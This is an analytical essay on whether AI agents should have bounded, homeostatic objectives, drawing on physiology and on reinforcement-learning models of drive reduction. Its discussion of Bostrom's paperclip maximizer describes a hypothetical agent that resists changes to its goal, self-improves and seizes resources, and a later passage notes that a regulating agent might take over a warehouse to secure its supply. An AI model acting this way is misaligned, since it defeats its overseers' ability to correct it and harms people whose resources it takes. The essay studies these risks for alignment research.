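# The argument from biological homeostasis for building bounded AI agents

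## The argument and the biology behind it

Living things keep many of their internal conditions near a target instead of pushing each as high as possible. A healthy person's temperature stays close to 37°C, and the body corrects both rises and falls. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, conclude that artificial agents should have objectives of the same form. An agent is a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of some end, and its objective determines how well each outcome scores. The researchers propose giving agents targets to reach and hold, so that an agent has no reason to keep increasing a quantity past its target.

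Paperclips are the standard example. Suppose a factory owner asks one agent for 100 paperclips and another for as many as possible. The first agent has a bounded objective, meaning that its score has a best attainable value, beyond which more paperclips add nothing or do harm. At 60 paperclips it is 40 short, at 100 it can do no better, and at 140 it has overshot by 40. For the second agent, another paperclip is always better, so it never has a reason to stop.

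### Negative feedback and homeostasis

A thermostat is the usual introduction to the biology, and *Homeostasis* (Billman, 2020) explains how one works. Room temperature is the regulated variable, the quantity that the system holds steady. A thermometer measures it, and the thermostat compares the reading with the set point, the temperature the householder has chosen. The difference between the two is the error. If the room is too warm, the thermostat turns the cooling on and the heating off; if it is too cold, it does the reverse. The thermometer then registers the new temperature, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this negative feedback because the response opposes the deviation that triggered it. In positive feedback, the response adds to the deviation. A system can also act before any error appears, which engineers call feedforward. For example, a furnace might start as soon as someone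 opens a window in January, before the room cools.

Blood pressure is regulated in a similar way, but with more parts. It is the product of the volume of blood the heart ejects per beat, the number of beats per minute, and the resistance of the vessels. When the pressure rises, nerve endings in the large arteries fire faster, sending signals to a cluster of cells in the brainstem. Other nerves then slow the heart, weaken each beat and let the vessels widen, which lowers all three quantities and therefore the pressure. During exercise the same reflex operates around a higher pressure, so a runner's heart can beat fast without the reflex slowing it to its resting rate.

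Some physiologists have put the relation into an equation. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, quote a version for body temperature that the physiologist H. T. Hammel published in 1965:

R − R₀ = α(Tₕ − Tₛₑₜ)

Here Tₕ is the measured temperature, Tₛₑₜ the set point, R the rate at which the body burns fuel, R₀ its basal rate, and α a constant that sets how strongly the body responds. For heat production α has to be negative, so that the body burns more fuel when its temperature is below the set point. The response is proportional to the error, so at the set point the body burns fuel only at its basal rate. The case for bounded AI agents relies on this last property, because it means that an animal at its set point has nothing more to do to regulate that variable.

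The idea predates the equation. The French physiologist Claude Bernard (1813–1878) distinguished the world outside an animal from its internal environment, the plasma and lymph that bathe its tissues. In his last book he sorted living things by how far they depend on their surroundings. Seeds are dormant. Plants, invertebrates and cold-blooded vertebrates are active, but their activity speeds up and slows down with the weather. Birds and mammals keep their inner fluids so nearly constant that they can stay active whatever the conditions outside. Bernard called this fixity of the internal environment "the condition of free and independent life".

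Billman stresses that in Bernard's claim, stability comes first and independence follows from it. Bernard was describing what regulation makes possible. A mammal that keeps its blood warm can forage through a winter that immobilises a lizard, and his account sets no limit on how much it gathers. The step from stable internal conditions to modest behaviour therefore needs a separate argument.

Walter Cannon, an American physiologist, coined the word homeostasis in 1926 and popularized it in his 1932 book *The Wisdom of the Body*. It means keeping an internal variable within a narrow range despite disturbance. He used the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" to allow for variation, and the figures that Bechtel and Bich reproduce from his 1929 paper are ranges. Normal human temperature runs from 36.3 to 37.3°C over the day. A person may survive a fall to 24°C, but can't be active at that temperature,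 while a temperature that stays at 42 or 43°C is dangerous because certain proteins in the nerve cells coagulate. Blood glucose normally lies between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre. Above that range, the surplus seeps into connective tissue, and the liver and muscles store some of it as glycogen; below it, glycogen turns back into glucose. Serious symptoms appear at around 45, and above 180 the sugar overflows into the kidneys. Both variables have a lower and an upper limit, and too much of either is itself harmful.

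The description of these processes as comparisons with a stored value came after Cannon, from the cyberneticists, a group around the mathematician Norbert Wiener who applied the theory of engineered control systems to animals in the 1940s. Bechtel and Bich think this description narrowed Cannon's idea, and Kuang and Naik (2026), in *How should we teach homeostasis?*, criticize textbooks on similar grounds. On their account, a healthy variable oscillates within limits around a set point, which can itself shift when conditions change. Physiologists also dispute whether any part of the body stores a set point. *Linking the Extended Autonomic System with the Homeostat Theory* (2024), a paper on disorders of the involuntary nervous system, calls the comparators that set-point theories posit "metaphorical constructs". The analogy between thermostats and animals is therefore looser than it looks,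 because a thermostat has a dial that holds its set point and the body may have no equivalent part.

### The worry about maximizers

A maximizer is an agent that chooses whatever action gives the highest expected score on its objective, meaning the average score over the possible results, weighted by their probability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used paperclips to show what such an agent might do in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He pointed out that a machine far more intelligent than any human need not share human motives, and that its sole goal could be something as arbitrary as making as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

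This behavior follows from maximizing a score and requires no malice. If the score is the number of paperclips, any action that raises the expected number is better than any action that leaves it unchanged, so almost anything scores higher than resting. Steel, energy and factories all raise the number. The Alignment Forum's article *paperclip maximizer* explains that the machine would also make itself more intelligent, because intelligence yields paperclips, and would then use the gain to improve itself again. Changing the machine's goal would lower the expected number of paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from doing so. Bostrom makes the general point that an agent whose top goal is X will not rationally turn itself into an agent that wants Y if the change makes X less likely.

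Bostrom exempted people from this reasoning because they have competing drives that depend on their state, and may have no top goal. He advised engineers to avoid this pattern and build an agent with friendliness as its one explicit top goal, since such an agent would try to keep that goal. People who argue from homeostasis start from the same contrast but conclude that designers should copy the human pattern of limited, competing drives.

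One can also argue for limits without appealing to biology. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that a written objective never fully captures the developer's intention, and that training never produces a model that fully satisfies the written objective. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimizes hard for it. Since nobody can tell in advance the point at which this happens, they conclude that the optimization of general-purpose AI needs a principled limit. This gives the conclusion of the homeostatic case independent support. It also raises a problem for that case, because if training does not reliably produce the objective a developer writes down, writing down a bounded objective does not guarantee a bounded agent.

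### Pihlakas's statement of the case

Roland Pihlakas has argued for homeostatic AI agents since 2017. In January 2025, he combined his arguments in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

Pihlakas starts from the observation that an organism has several needs and must meet all of them. Eating twice the normal amount does not make up for having nothing to drink. An agent that simply adds up its successes scores two units of food and no water the same as one unit of each, so if food is easier to find, it will keep collecting food. If the agent instead has a target of one unit of each, the lopsided result is one unit over on food and one under on water, and only the balanced result has no error. In his formal version,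 the penalty grows with the square of each gap, so the agent does best to attend to whichever need is furthest from its target.

Pihlakas argues that too much of what an agent seeks is as bad as too little. Excess harms the objective itself, apart from any side effects on other goals, as overheating harms an animal that was seeking warmth. He thinks this is true of "most or even all biological objectives", and he distinguishes it from mild optimization, the idea that an agent should not try too hard. An agent that tries only moderately hard may still value a 101st paperclip, while one with a target of exactly 100 has a reason to avoid making it.

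Once every variable is near its target, the agent can rest. Pihlakas describes it as no longer scanning the universe for improvements, and an agent that sits idle after making its 100 paperclips has less opportunity to do damage. It also has less at stake, because it can gain only so much by filling an order for 100, whereas an agent with an open order always stands to gain more from a larger supply of steel than from anything it has done so far. Pihlakas also expects such a bounded agent to accept correction more easily, because its design assumes that people may change the targets, and at rest it has no strong reason to stop them.

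How long an agent rests after meeting a need depends on the need. A person's appetite for novelty may be satisfied today and return tomorrow, and Pihlakas grants that such a want is limited at any one time but not over a lifetime. He also sees a danger in targets that the agent cannot reach. Such a need always remains the furthest from satisfaction, so it absorbs all the agent's effort and produces the single-mindedness that the design was supposed to prevent. His remedy is triage, meaning that the agent has to be able to give up on some goals.

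Pihlakas claims that homeostasis is necessary for safe AI, as the word "essential" in his title indicates, but not that it is sufficient. He accepts that no single design framework will solve every problem of AI safety. He also allows that instrumental goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else, may be open-ended. His examples are money and protection against future risks. For these goals he borrows a weaker principle from economics, diminishing returns, under which each further unit is worth less than the one before, though possibly never nothing. An agent that already has a great deal of money would then usually do better by turning to something it lacks. This is a large concession, because the paperclip maximizer wants steel, energy and intelligence as means. If means can remain open-ended, restraining the agent depends on how quickly the returns diminish and on what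 else it cares about.

As evidence that the design works in engineered systems, he cites control theory, which has always used targets, and his own workforce-planning software, which has balanced objectives this way for fifteen years. Software that draws up staff rotas is very different from an agent that acts in the world and can look for ways around its limits.

The psychologist Mark Muraven had already proposed people as the model in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017). He noted that people rarely pursue a single final goal obsessively, and that others regard those who do as ill. He described human motivation as a hierarchy of feedback loops, with a few basic needs at the top, such as survival, competence and the company of others. Each need generates smaller goals, which interfere with one another. To pursue one goal, a person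 has to suppress the rest, but this suppression weakens over time until another goal breaks through. Muraven called this goal fatigue and recommended building it into machines.

Muraven's explanation of moderation differs from Pihlakas's. He argues that people stop an activity even when they still enjoy it and are still making progress, so satiety is not the reason. They stop painting, playing video games or even, for a while, taking heroin. If he is right, much human moderation comes from conflict between goals and from the effort of self-control, and an engineer who copied only the set points would leave out these causes. The research he cites on that effort is largely his own, and he starts from the generous assumption that evolution and upbringing have made people good at pursuing goals.

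### The four premises

Put together, the case for bounded AI agents rests on four premises:

1. Organisms regulate many variables toward targets and do not maximize.
2. This regulation is what keeps their behaviour moderate.
3. An agent with regulated objectives will act within limits.
4. Engineers can copy this form of objective into an artificial agent, where it will work as it does in animals.

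The conclusion is that designers should build the objectives of AI agents this way.

Premise 1 makes one claim about the inside of the body and another about the whole animal. Cannon's figures for glucose and temperature support the first, but they don't show whether an animal that keeps both steady also seeks food, mates or territory without limit. Premise 2 makes a causal claim, and there are alternative explanations besides Muraven's fatigue. A lion that sleeps after a kill may be sated, or another hunt may take more energy than it would provide.

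Premise 3 is about agents in general, so its truth does not depend on animals. A direct proof of it would make the biology almost unnecessary, except as a source of ideas. Nobody making the argument has such a proof, so they rely on animals as evidence that agents with limited needs behave moderately in practice. Premise 4 therefore matters a great deal, because an animal tires, can be in only one place and dies if it neglects its set points, and none of this may be true of software.

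All four assume that an agent cannot regulate and maximize at the same time, but a regulator can also be a maximizer. An AI agent penalized for every departure from its targets will look for the action that makes the expected penalty smallest, which makes it a maximizer by the definition given above. The distinction seems obvious when the examples are a thermostat and a machine that turns planets into paperclips, but even a thermostat can be described as minimizing the gap between the room's temperature and the set point.

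## Whether regulating is different from maximizing

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* Pihlakas gives a formula for his agent's reward, the number that tells a learning agent how well it is doing:

reward = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

The sum runs over the agent's needs. Each weight wᵢ sets how much a need matters, and squaring the gap makes an excess count the same as an equal shortfall. His agent needs one unit each of food and water, with both weights at 1. Two units of food and no water score −2, half a unit of each scores −0.5, and one unit of each scores 0, the highest possible score. An agent that maximizes this reward will collect one unit of each and then try to keep those amounts, so it is also a regulator.

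Hammel's equation for body temperature gives the body's response to each temperature directly, without comparing possible responses. A household thermostat works the same way. It can switch the heating or cooling on or off, but it cannot search for other actions. Pihlakas's formula, by contrast, only scores outcomes, so something else, such as a planner or a learning algorithm, has to search for the actions that produce them. A thermostat is harmless in large part because it has so few possible responses, and a designer loses that safeguard by giving the same set point to a system that searches.

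### Reward as a reduction in drive

The best-developed account of regulation by a learning agent comes from neuroscience. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) combined models of homeostasis with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Models of homeostasis explained why a hungry animal eats but not how it learns where to find food. Reinforcement learning explained that learning but left open what makes an outcome rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin proposed that an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its set points.

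They represent the animal's internal condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, such as glucose, temperature or the concentration of the blood. The set points together make up another point in the same space. The drive D measures how far apart the two are:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current value of a variable, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m are adjustable numbers. Setting both to 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

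r = D(now) − D(next)

A meal's reward is therefore equal to the hunger it removes. If the animal is already at its set point, the same meal raises the drive, so the reward is negative.

This looks like a different objective from Pihlakas's. His formula scores the agent's condition, while Keramati and Gutkin's scores the change in it. If an agent is starving and its hunger stays the same, his formula penalizes it at every step, while theirs gives it a score of zero. One might expect an agent using their formula to tolerate hunger that an agent using his would hurry to relieve.

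### Why the two objectives agree

The two objectives recommend the same behaviour once the agent discounts the future. A discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which reward is multiplied for each step it lies in the future. If D₀ is the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later and so on, the agent's total discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice, once when the agent arrives at that condition and once when it leaves. D₁ appears as −D₁ and then as +γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ appears as −γD₂ and +γ²D₂, which make −(1 − γ)γD₂. Collecting the terms gives

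total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) D_t

where the sum starts at t = 1. Nothing the agent does can change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1. The only way to raise the total is to lower the sum, which adds up the agent's later drives and gives more weight to the early ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the policy that collects the most reward is the one that stays nearest the set point.

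In this example, a single variable starts 2 units from its set point, and the drive is the square of the deviation. The table compares three routes back to the set point.

| Deviations | Drives | Rewards | Total at γ = 0.9 | Total at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 4, 1, 0 | 3, 1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 2, 10, 0 | 4, 100, 0 | −96, 100 | −6 | 4 |

With discounting, the agent does best to start moving the variable back toward its set point immediately. Without discounting, 1 − γ is zero, so the total reward depends only on where the agent starts and ends. The last route takes the variable to five times its starting distance from the set point but still earns 4, the same as the other routes, because the agent regains on the way back all the reward it lost on the way out.

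Keramati and Gutkin concluded that animals must discount future rewards for reward-seeking to keep them stable. One reviewer, whose comments *eLife* published with the paper, thought the theory itself created the problem that discounting was meant to solve, since an animal whose temperature had reached 45°C could not recover to collect the reward for cooling down. In reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation of discounting. They also added simulations in which agents that started 30 units from the set point and moved one unit at a time learned to stay near it. The furthest any of 100,000 agents strayed in 1,500 trials was 61 units. The agents did tend to turn back, but at least one would have died if a deviation of 45 units were fatal.

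Pihlakas's formula penalizes the deviation itself at every step. Excluding the shared starting point, a route with deviations of 2, 1 and 0 scores −1, while one with deviations of 2, 2 and 0 scores −4, so the formula favors the faster route even without discounting. An agent needs discounting to prefer the faster route only if it is rewarded for reducing the deviation.

Another comment was that the equivalence holds only within Keramati and Gutkin's theory, because it follows from how they define drive and reward. This has some force as a criticism of a theory of animals, since a definition can't show what a rat's brain computes. It matters much less here, because whether an agent can regulate and maximize at the same time is a question about the two concepts, and one consistent example is enough to show that it can.

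Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers only routes that end at the set point, a condition that matters for engineered agents. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives the exact version for an episode that stops after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is. The final drive then counts for more than it would if the agent carried on, ten times as much at γ = 0.9. Suppose an agent can either go from a deviation of 2 to 0 and drift back to 1, or stay at 2 and reach 0 on the last step. The first route earns 3.1 and the second 3.6, although the first keeps the variable much closer to its set point overall. An agent with a deadline can therefore collect more reward by neglecting a need until the end. Over a long run, discounting makes the final term negligible and the equivalence holds again.

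Keramati and Gutkin also assumed that the internal state doesn't change when the agent does nothing, so an agent could reach its set point once and never act again. Real bodies use up what they take in. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, let the state drift continuously and showed that the equivalence still holds. Their agent has to keep acting to stay at its set point. Whether an agent can come to rest, as Pihlakas pictures, therefore depends on what it regulates. An agent that counts paperclips in a box may be able to stop at a hundred, because the number doesn't change on its own, but an agent that regulates the charge in a battery or the stock in a busy shop has to keep acting.

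### A regulator that plans ahead

Because the agent maximizes reward over time, it can respond to errors before they occur. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, just after a cue. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated agent learned to do the same, since warming early reduced the later drop in temperature.

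Regulation over time can even require an agent to move away from a set point for a while. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, which is an error in temperature but helps the body clear an infection that disturbs other variables, so it can lower the total error over the whole illness. A thermostat's next action can be predicted from its reading and its setting, but an agent's current state and set point would not be enough to predict this kind of behavior, because the agent's best action also depends on what it expects to happen and what options it has.

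### What the shape of the drive explains

When n > m > 1, Keramati and Gutkin's drive function reproduces several familiar features of animal behaviour. If n = 4 and m = 2, for example, the drive for a single need is the square of the deviation.

Satiation follows from this. For an animal 2 units short of food, the first unit lowers the drive from 4 to 1, a reward of 3. The second gives a reward of 1, and a third would overshoot the set point and give a reward of −1. The reward for a portion therefore rises with its size up to the amount the animal lacks and then falls. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a test of their theory, because in some earlier models reward increases linearly with portion size. They also reproduce the result of a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals worked for water delivered partly by mouth and partly through a tube into the stomach. The animals stopped after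 the same total amount, however the experimenter divided it.

Deprivation makes the same food worth more to an animal. One unit is worth 3 when the animal is 2 units short and 9 when it is 5 units short. Consistent with this, hungrier rats keep pressing a lever for longer when each reward takes more presses than the last.

In Keramati and Gutkin's model, one need can also reduce the value of meeting another. If an animal is 2 units short of food and has enough water, a unit of food is worth 3. If it is also 3 units short of water, the same food is worth only about 0.8, because thirst now accounts for most of the drive. They cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Pihlakas's formula simply adds the squared gaps, so the food is worth 3 whether or not the agent is thirsty. His thirsty agent still turns to water first,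 because the water gap is larger and a unit of water is worth 5.

The last feature is risk aversion. Suppose an animal that is 3 units short can choose between 2 units for certain and an even chance of 4 units or nothing. Both options average 2 units. The certain option lowers the drive from 9 to 1, a reward of 8. The gamble also gives a reward of 8 if it succeeds, since 4 units overshoot by 1, but it gives nothing if it fails, so its average reward is 4. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent choosing between a steady and a variable supply of energy learned to prefer the steady one.

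A risk-averse homeostatic agent is averse only to variation in its own regulated variables, so it is not necessarily cautious in the way people want a powerful AI agent to be. If securing a steady supply meant taking over the warehouse, its risk aversion would give it a reason to do so.

The theory is also limited to rewards that have a regulated variable behind them, and its authors leave social rewards and the appeal of novelty for later work. It shows that an animal could maximize reward by regulating, but not that everything an animal finds rewarding is a case of regulation.

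### Three things that "bounded" can mean

If a regulator can be a maximizer, the case for bounded agents depends on what "bounded" means. People use the word for at least three properties: a maximum value for the objective, a limit on the effort an agent puts into a task, and a limit on the agent's effects on the rest of the world. A homeostatic target gives the objective a maximum value, but that does not imply either of the other two limits.

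An agent can have a reason to use unlimited resources even when its score has a maximum. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing to the score, but the agent can't be completely certain that the first car is pink and will stay pink. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success has a higher expected score than a plan with a 0.999 chance, and a more elaborate plan might add another 9. If the agent can always become more certain by using a little more energy, it has a reason to use all the energy it can get. Soares makes the same comparison in a set of lecture slides, *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, using a magic broom told to fill a cauldron.

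Replacing this all-or-nothing score with a squared error doesn't help either. Suppose an agent has made its 100 paperclips but thinks there is a 1% chance that it miscounted by one. Its expected penalty is 0.01, and a recount would lower it. The formula includes no penalty for the effort of counting, so another check is always at least slightly worthwhile unless some other need competes for the agent's time.

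An agent can reach its goal with little effort and still have large effects on the world. In an example adapted from Arbital's *Low impact*, an agent paints the car pink with tiny self-replicating machines that go on replicating after the job is done. The agent still gets the full score because the car is pink and nothing in its objective refers to the machines. Releasing them could even have been the easiest way to do the job. Conversely, an agent designed to have little impact might go to extraordinary lengths to reduce its impact from very small to zero, a problem also described on Arbital.

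Pihlakas does not rely on targets alone for these limits. He suggests adding objectives for low impact and few side effects to the same sum. He also warns that an agent with too strong a safety objective might use up the universe's resources verifying that it is safe, so he suggests giving safety checks diminishing returns as well. These additions are sensible, but they are separate from the targets. Soares describes a safe task as one bounded in space, in time, in how fully it can be achieved and in the effort it takes. A set point limits only how fully the task can be achieved. Other proposals cap the reward or have the agent accept any outcome that is good enough, a strategy known as satisficing.

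### No limit on how bad things can get

An agent penalized by squared error scores 0 at its target, which is the best possible score, and its score falls without limit as it moves away. This weakens the claim that a bounded agent has little at stake, because an agent far from its target has a great deal to gain. An unfilled order for 100 paperclips carries a penalty of 10,000, and one for 1,000 carries a penalty of 1,000,000. The gains become small as the agent nears its target: the first paperclip of the smaller order improves the score by 199 and the last by only 1.

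The steep penalties are partly deliberate. Pihlakas wants a serious breach of a safety objective to count almost like a breach of an absolute rule. Squaring has that effect, but it has it on every objective in the sum. Suppose one objective is to harm nobody, and harming one person counts as a gap of 1. An agent that could fill the order for 1,000 paperclips only by harming someone would do it, unless the weight on harm were a million times the weight on paperclips. To set the weights, the designer would have to anticipate the largest possible gap in any objective.

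Rare disasters also strongly influence an agent that minimizes its expected squared distance from a target. A 1% chance of being 100 units from the target carries the same expected penalty as certainly being 10 units away. Even an agent that is exactly on target can therefore have a strong reason to guard against unlikely disturbances. The squared penalty also gives a lot of influence over the agent to anyone who can push one of its variables far from the target, or credibly threaten to.

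An animal's drive can't grow forever, because the animal dies first. Laurencon and colleagues build this into their model by assuming that the body limits every internal variable. A number in a program need not have such limits. By contrast, the agent in the pink car example scores either 1 or 0, so it can never do worse than 0. It has no reason to become more desperate as its situation gets worse, although it still has a reason to keep making success more certain.

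### What is left of the contrast

We can predict very little about how a system will behave from the fact that it can be called a maximizer. Keramati and Gutkin point out that even a system with no stored set point, which comes to rest where opposing influences balance, can be redescribed as lowering a drive. The same description fits a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The defensible version of Premise 1 therefore concerns what organisms seek, not whether they maximize. It is that the things they seek have a best amount, whereas the paperclip maximizer seeks something of which more is always better.

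Regulating is different from maximizing, and an agent that regulates lacks the most direct motive for endless growth. It can still have other motives to keep growing, such as wanting certainty, guarding against disturbances or being far from its target.

The difference also affects what it takes to make an agent stop. Suppose an agent earns one point for every paperclip and loses half a point for the effort of making it. It gains half a point each time, so it never stops. If the deduction for effort rises to two points, it makes no paperclips at all. An agent with a target of 100 and a squared penalty for missing it starts in either case, because its first paperclip is worth 199 points. It stops at 100 if the deduction is half a point, and at 99 if the deduction is two points, because the hundredth paperclip is worth only one point.

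## How closely organisms hold their variables to a target

Premise 1 is true only if the things organisms seek have a best amount. The evidence is strongest for variables such as temperature and the concentration of the blood, where a large deviation can kill an animal within hours or days. It is weaker for protein and weakest for body weight.

### Core temperature

People sweat when they are too hot and shiver when they are too cold. The gap between the core temperatures at which sweating and shivering begin is how far core temperature can move without triggering either. Kakitsuba and Mekjavic (2017), in *Diurnal variation in the core interthreshold zone*, measured this gap in sixteen young men. Each wore a suit with cool water running through it, which kept his skin at about 28°C. He pedalled an exercise bike until he started to sweat, then sat still while his core cooled. A rise in his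 oxygen consumption marked the start of shivering. The session averages for the gap ranged from 0.13 to 0.33°C.

The gap between the temperatures that triggered sweating and shivering was narrow, but its position differed from man to man. One man started to shiver at 37.63°C, a temperature at which the other nine men in his group had already begun to sweat. A single human set point of 37°C therefore leaves out differences between people.

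The cold suits may also have made the gap look narrower than it usually is, because cold skin can set off shivering before the core has cooled. According to *Severe hypoglycemia reduces the shivering threshold in rabbits*, blood vessels in the fingers and toes normally constrict first, which keeps heat in the core. Shivering starts only after the core has cooled by about another 1°C. Shivering can raise heat production about fivefold, and people can sustain a threefold rise for three or four hours before their muscles tire.

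*Association of body temperature and mortality in critically ill patients*, an analysis of more than 118,000 people in intensive care, found that survival was highest at 37.0°C and that deaths were more common among patients who spent longer outside the range from 36 to 38°C. Severe illness both disturbs temperature and causes death, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the harm came from the temperature itself.

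Humans tolerate a much smaller deviation above normal body temperature than below it. *Insights into pathophysiology and therapeutic strategies for heat stroke* puts the upper limit at 41.6 to 42.0°C sustained for an hour, about 5 degrees above normal. *Survival from cardiac arrest at a core temperature of 14.0 °C* (Kano, Nagama and colleagues, 2026) describes a 70-year-old woman who collapsed in a street in Sapporo when the air was at about −10°C. She reached hospital with no heartbeat and a temperature of 14.0°C. Doctors warmed her blood through a machine that did the work of her heart and lungs, and restarted her heart at 25.6°C. She went home after 68 days and could live independently. The lowest recorded temperature for an adult survivor is 13.7°C.

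Nobody functions at 14°C, and she lived only because of the machine. Even so, a body temperature 5 degrees too low is far less dangerous than one 5 degrees too high. Pihlakas's squared penalty and Keramati and Gutkin's drive both treat an excess and an equal shortfall as equally bad, which is wrong for body temperature, the textbook example of homeostasis. An engineer who copied the body would need separate penalties for excess and shortfall.

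### Water

The body controls the concentration of the blood even more tightly. Physiologists measure it as osmolality, the number of dissolved particles per kilogram of water. The normal range is about 280 to 290 mOsm/kg, according to *Outcome of Hospitalized Cancer Patients with Hypernatremia*, and a deviation of as little as 1% triggers a correction. *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis* (Szczepanska-Sadowska, 2025) puts the usual fluctuation at 1 to 2%.

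The human body corrects blood that is too concentrated and blood that is too dilute. Hughes, Mythen and Montgomery (2018), in *The sensitivity of the human thirst response to changes in plasma osmolality*, pooled twelve trials in which 167 people rated their thirst at different blood concentrations. Thirst began at about 285 mOsm/kg. The hormone vasopressin, which makes the kidneys retain water, starts to rise at almost the same point, with thresholds from 282 to 288 in the small experiments listed in *Water Intake, Water Balance, and the Elusive Daily Water Requirement*. When the blood is too dilute, vasopressin normally falls and the kidneys excrete the surplus water. In some patients vasopressin doesn't fall, and their blood stays dilute.

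Blood that is too concentrated or too dilute is dangerous. In *Early Plasma Osmolality Levels and Clinical Outcomes in Children*, a study of children in intensive care, 2 to 3% of those with an osmolality between 285 and 295 died, compared with 19% of those above 340. The study found no clear rise in deaths below 290, but *Osmolality (mosmol/kg H2O) versus osmolarity (mosmol/L)* reports that even mildly low blood sodium, the usual sign of dilute blood, is associated with longer hospital stays and higher mortality, and that severely low sodium makes the brain swell.

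*The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation* (Ryan, 2018) reports that drinking quenches thirst tens of minutes before the water reaches the circulation, yet animals drink about as much as they need. They must therefore use signals from the mouth, throat and gut to predict the water's effect. *Predicting changes in osmolality* (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021) describes two neural circuits that similarly adjust vasopressin release when an animal eats or drinks, before any detectable change in the blood.

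Because of this delay, the cue that makes an animal work for water can differ from the effect that makes it stop. Keramati and Gutkin describe a 1969 experiment that separated the two. Thirsty birds first learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected the green key and added a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount through a tube into the stomach for the other. The first group soon switched to the yellow key, pecked it rapidly and slowed down as their thirst faded. The second group never adopted it, although the water it delivered would have relieved their thirst.

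The birds thus worked for the feel or taste of water in the mouth. The companion experiment, which gave water by both routes, showed that the total amount they received made them stop.

Later work on mice shows that the internal effect can also teach an animal what to seek, given time. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, recorded from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning about rewards. Some of these neurons fired as thirsty mice licked water. About ten minutes after the mice began drinking, when the bottle was gone, 39% of the neurons became active as the blood grew more dilute. A salty drink that dehydrates produced no delayed rise. When two fluids differed only in how well they rehydrated the mice, the mice quickly learned to prefer the more hydrating one. They failed to learn this if the experimenters silenced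 the dopamine neurons after each drink. The birds may therefore have ignored the stomach tube because its benefit came too late for them to connect it with the key.

### Salt and protein

Rats normally avoid strong salt solutions, but they drink them eagerly after a drug has made them lose sodium in their urine (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*). The sodium-deficient rats want sodium in particular and show little interest in potassium salt. But they drink lithium chloride as readily as sodium chloride, probably because the same taste fibres respond to both, even though lithium does nothing to restore their sodium. As with the birds, the need is internal, but the animal finds the remedy by taste, which can mislead it.

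An appetite can persist after the deficit that caused it is gone, and one that starts out satiable can become almost open-ended. *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation* (Ramsay and Woods, 2014) reviews experiments in which researchers repeatedly depleted rats of sodium and let them recover. Many of the rats went on consuming too much salt for the rest of their lives. Szczepanska-Sadowska reports that blocking one type of receptor in the brain prevents this change, which suggests that the change is a form of learning.

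Protein is a useful test because an animal can't usually eat it alone. The biologists Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer gave young locusts pairs of foods, each unbalanced in a different way. The locusts ate from both foods in proportions that brought them to nearly the same intake of protein and carbohydrate, whichever pair they had. In *Obesity: the protein leverage hypothesis* (2005), Simpson and Raubenheimer applied the idea to people. Suppose a person eats until he has had a fixed amount of protein P, and protein supplies a fraction p of the energy in his food. His total energy intake E is then

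E = P / p

If fat and sugar dilute the protein, p falls and he eats more of everything.

Gosby, Conigrave and colleagues tested this in *Testing Protein Leverage in Lean Humans* (2011). Twenty-two lean volunteers spent three four-day periods in a laboratory where they could eat as much as they liked. Protein supplied 10, 15 or 25% of the energy in the food, and the researchers made the three menus look and taste alike. The volunteers ate 12% more energy on the 10% menu than on the 15% menu, mostly by snacking between meals. They ate about the same amount of energy on the 25% menu as on the 15% menu.

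The trial supports protein leverage, but the volunteers controlled their protein intake only loosely. To get as much protein from the 10% menu as from the 15% menu, they would have had to eat 50% more energy. They ate only 12% more, so their protein intake fell by about a quarter. On the 25% menu, their protein intake rose by about two thirds; to keep it constant, they would have had to eat 40% less energy. The volunteers therefore corrected part of the shortage and almost none of the excess, though four days may be too short for the full response to develop.

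### Allostasis and moving targets

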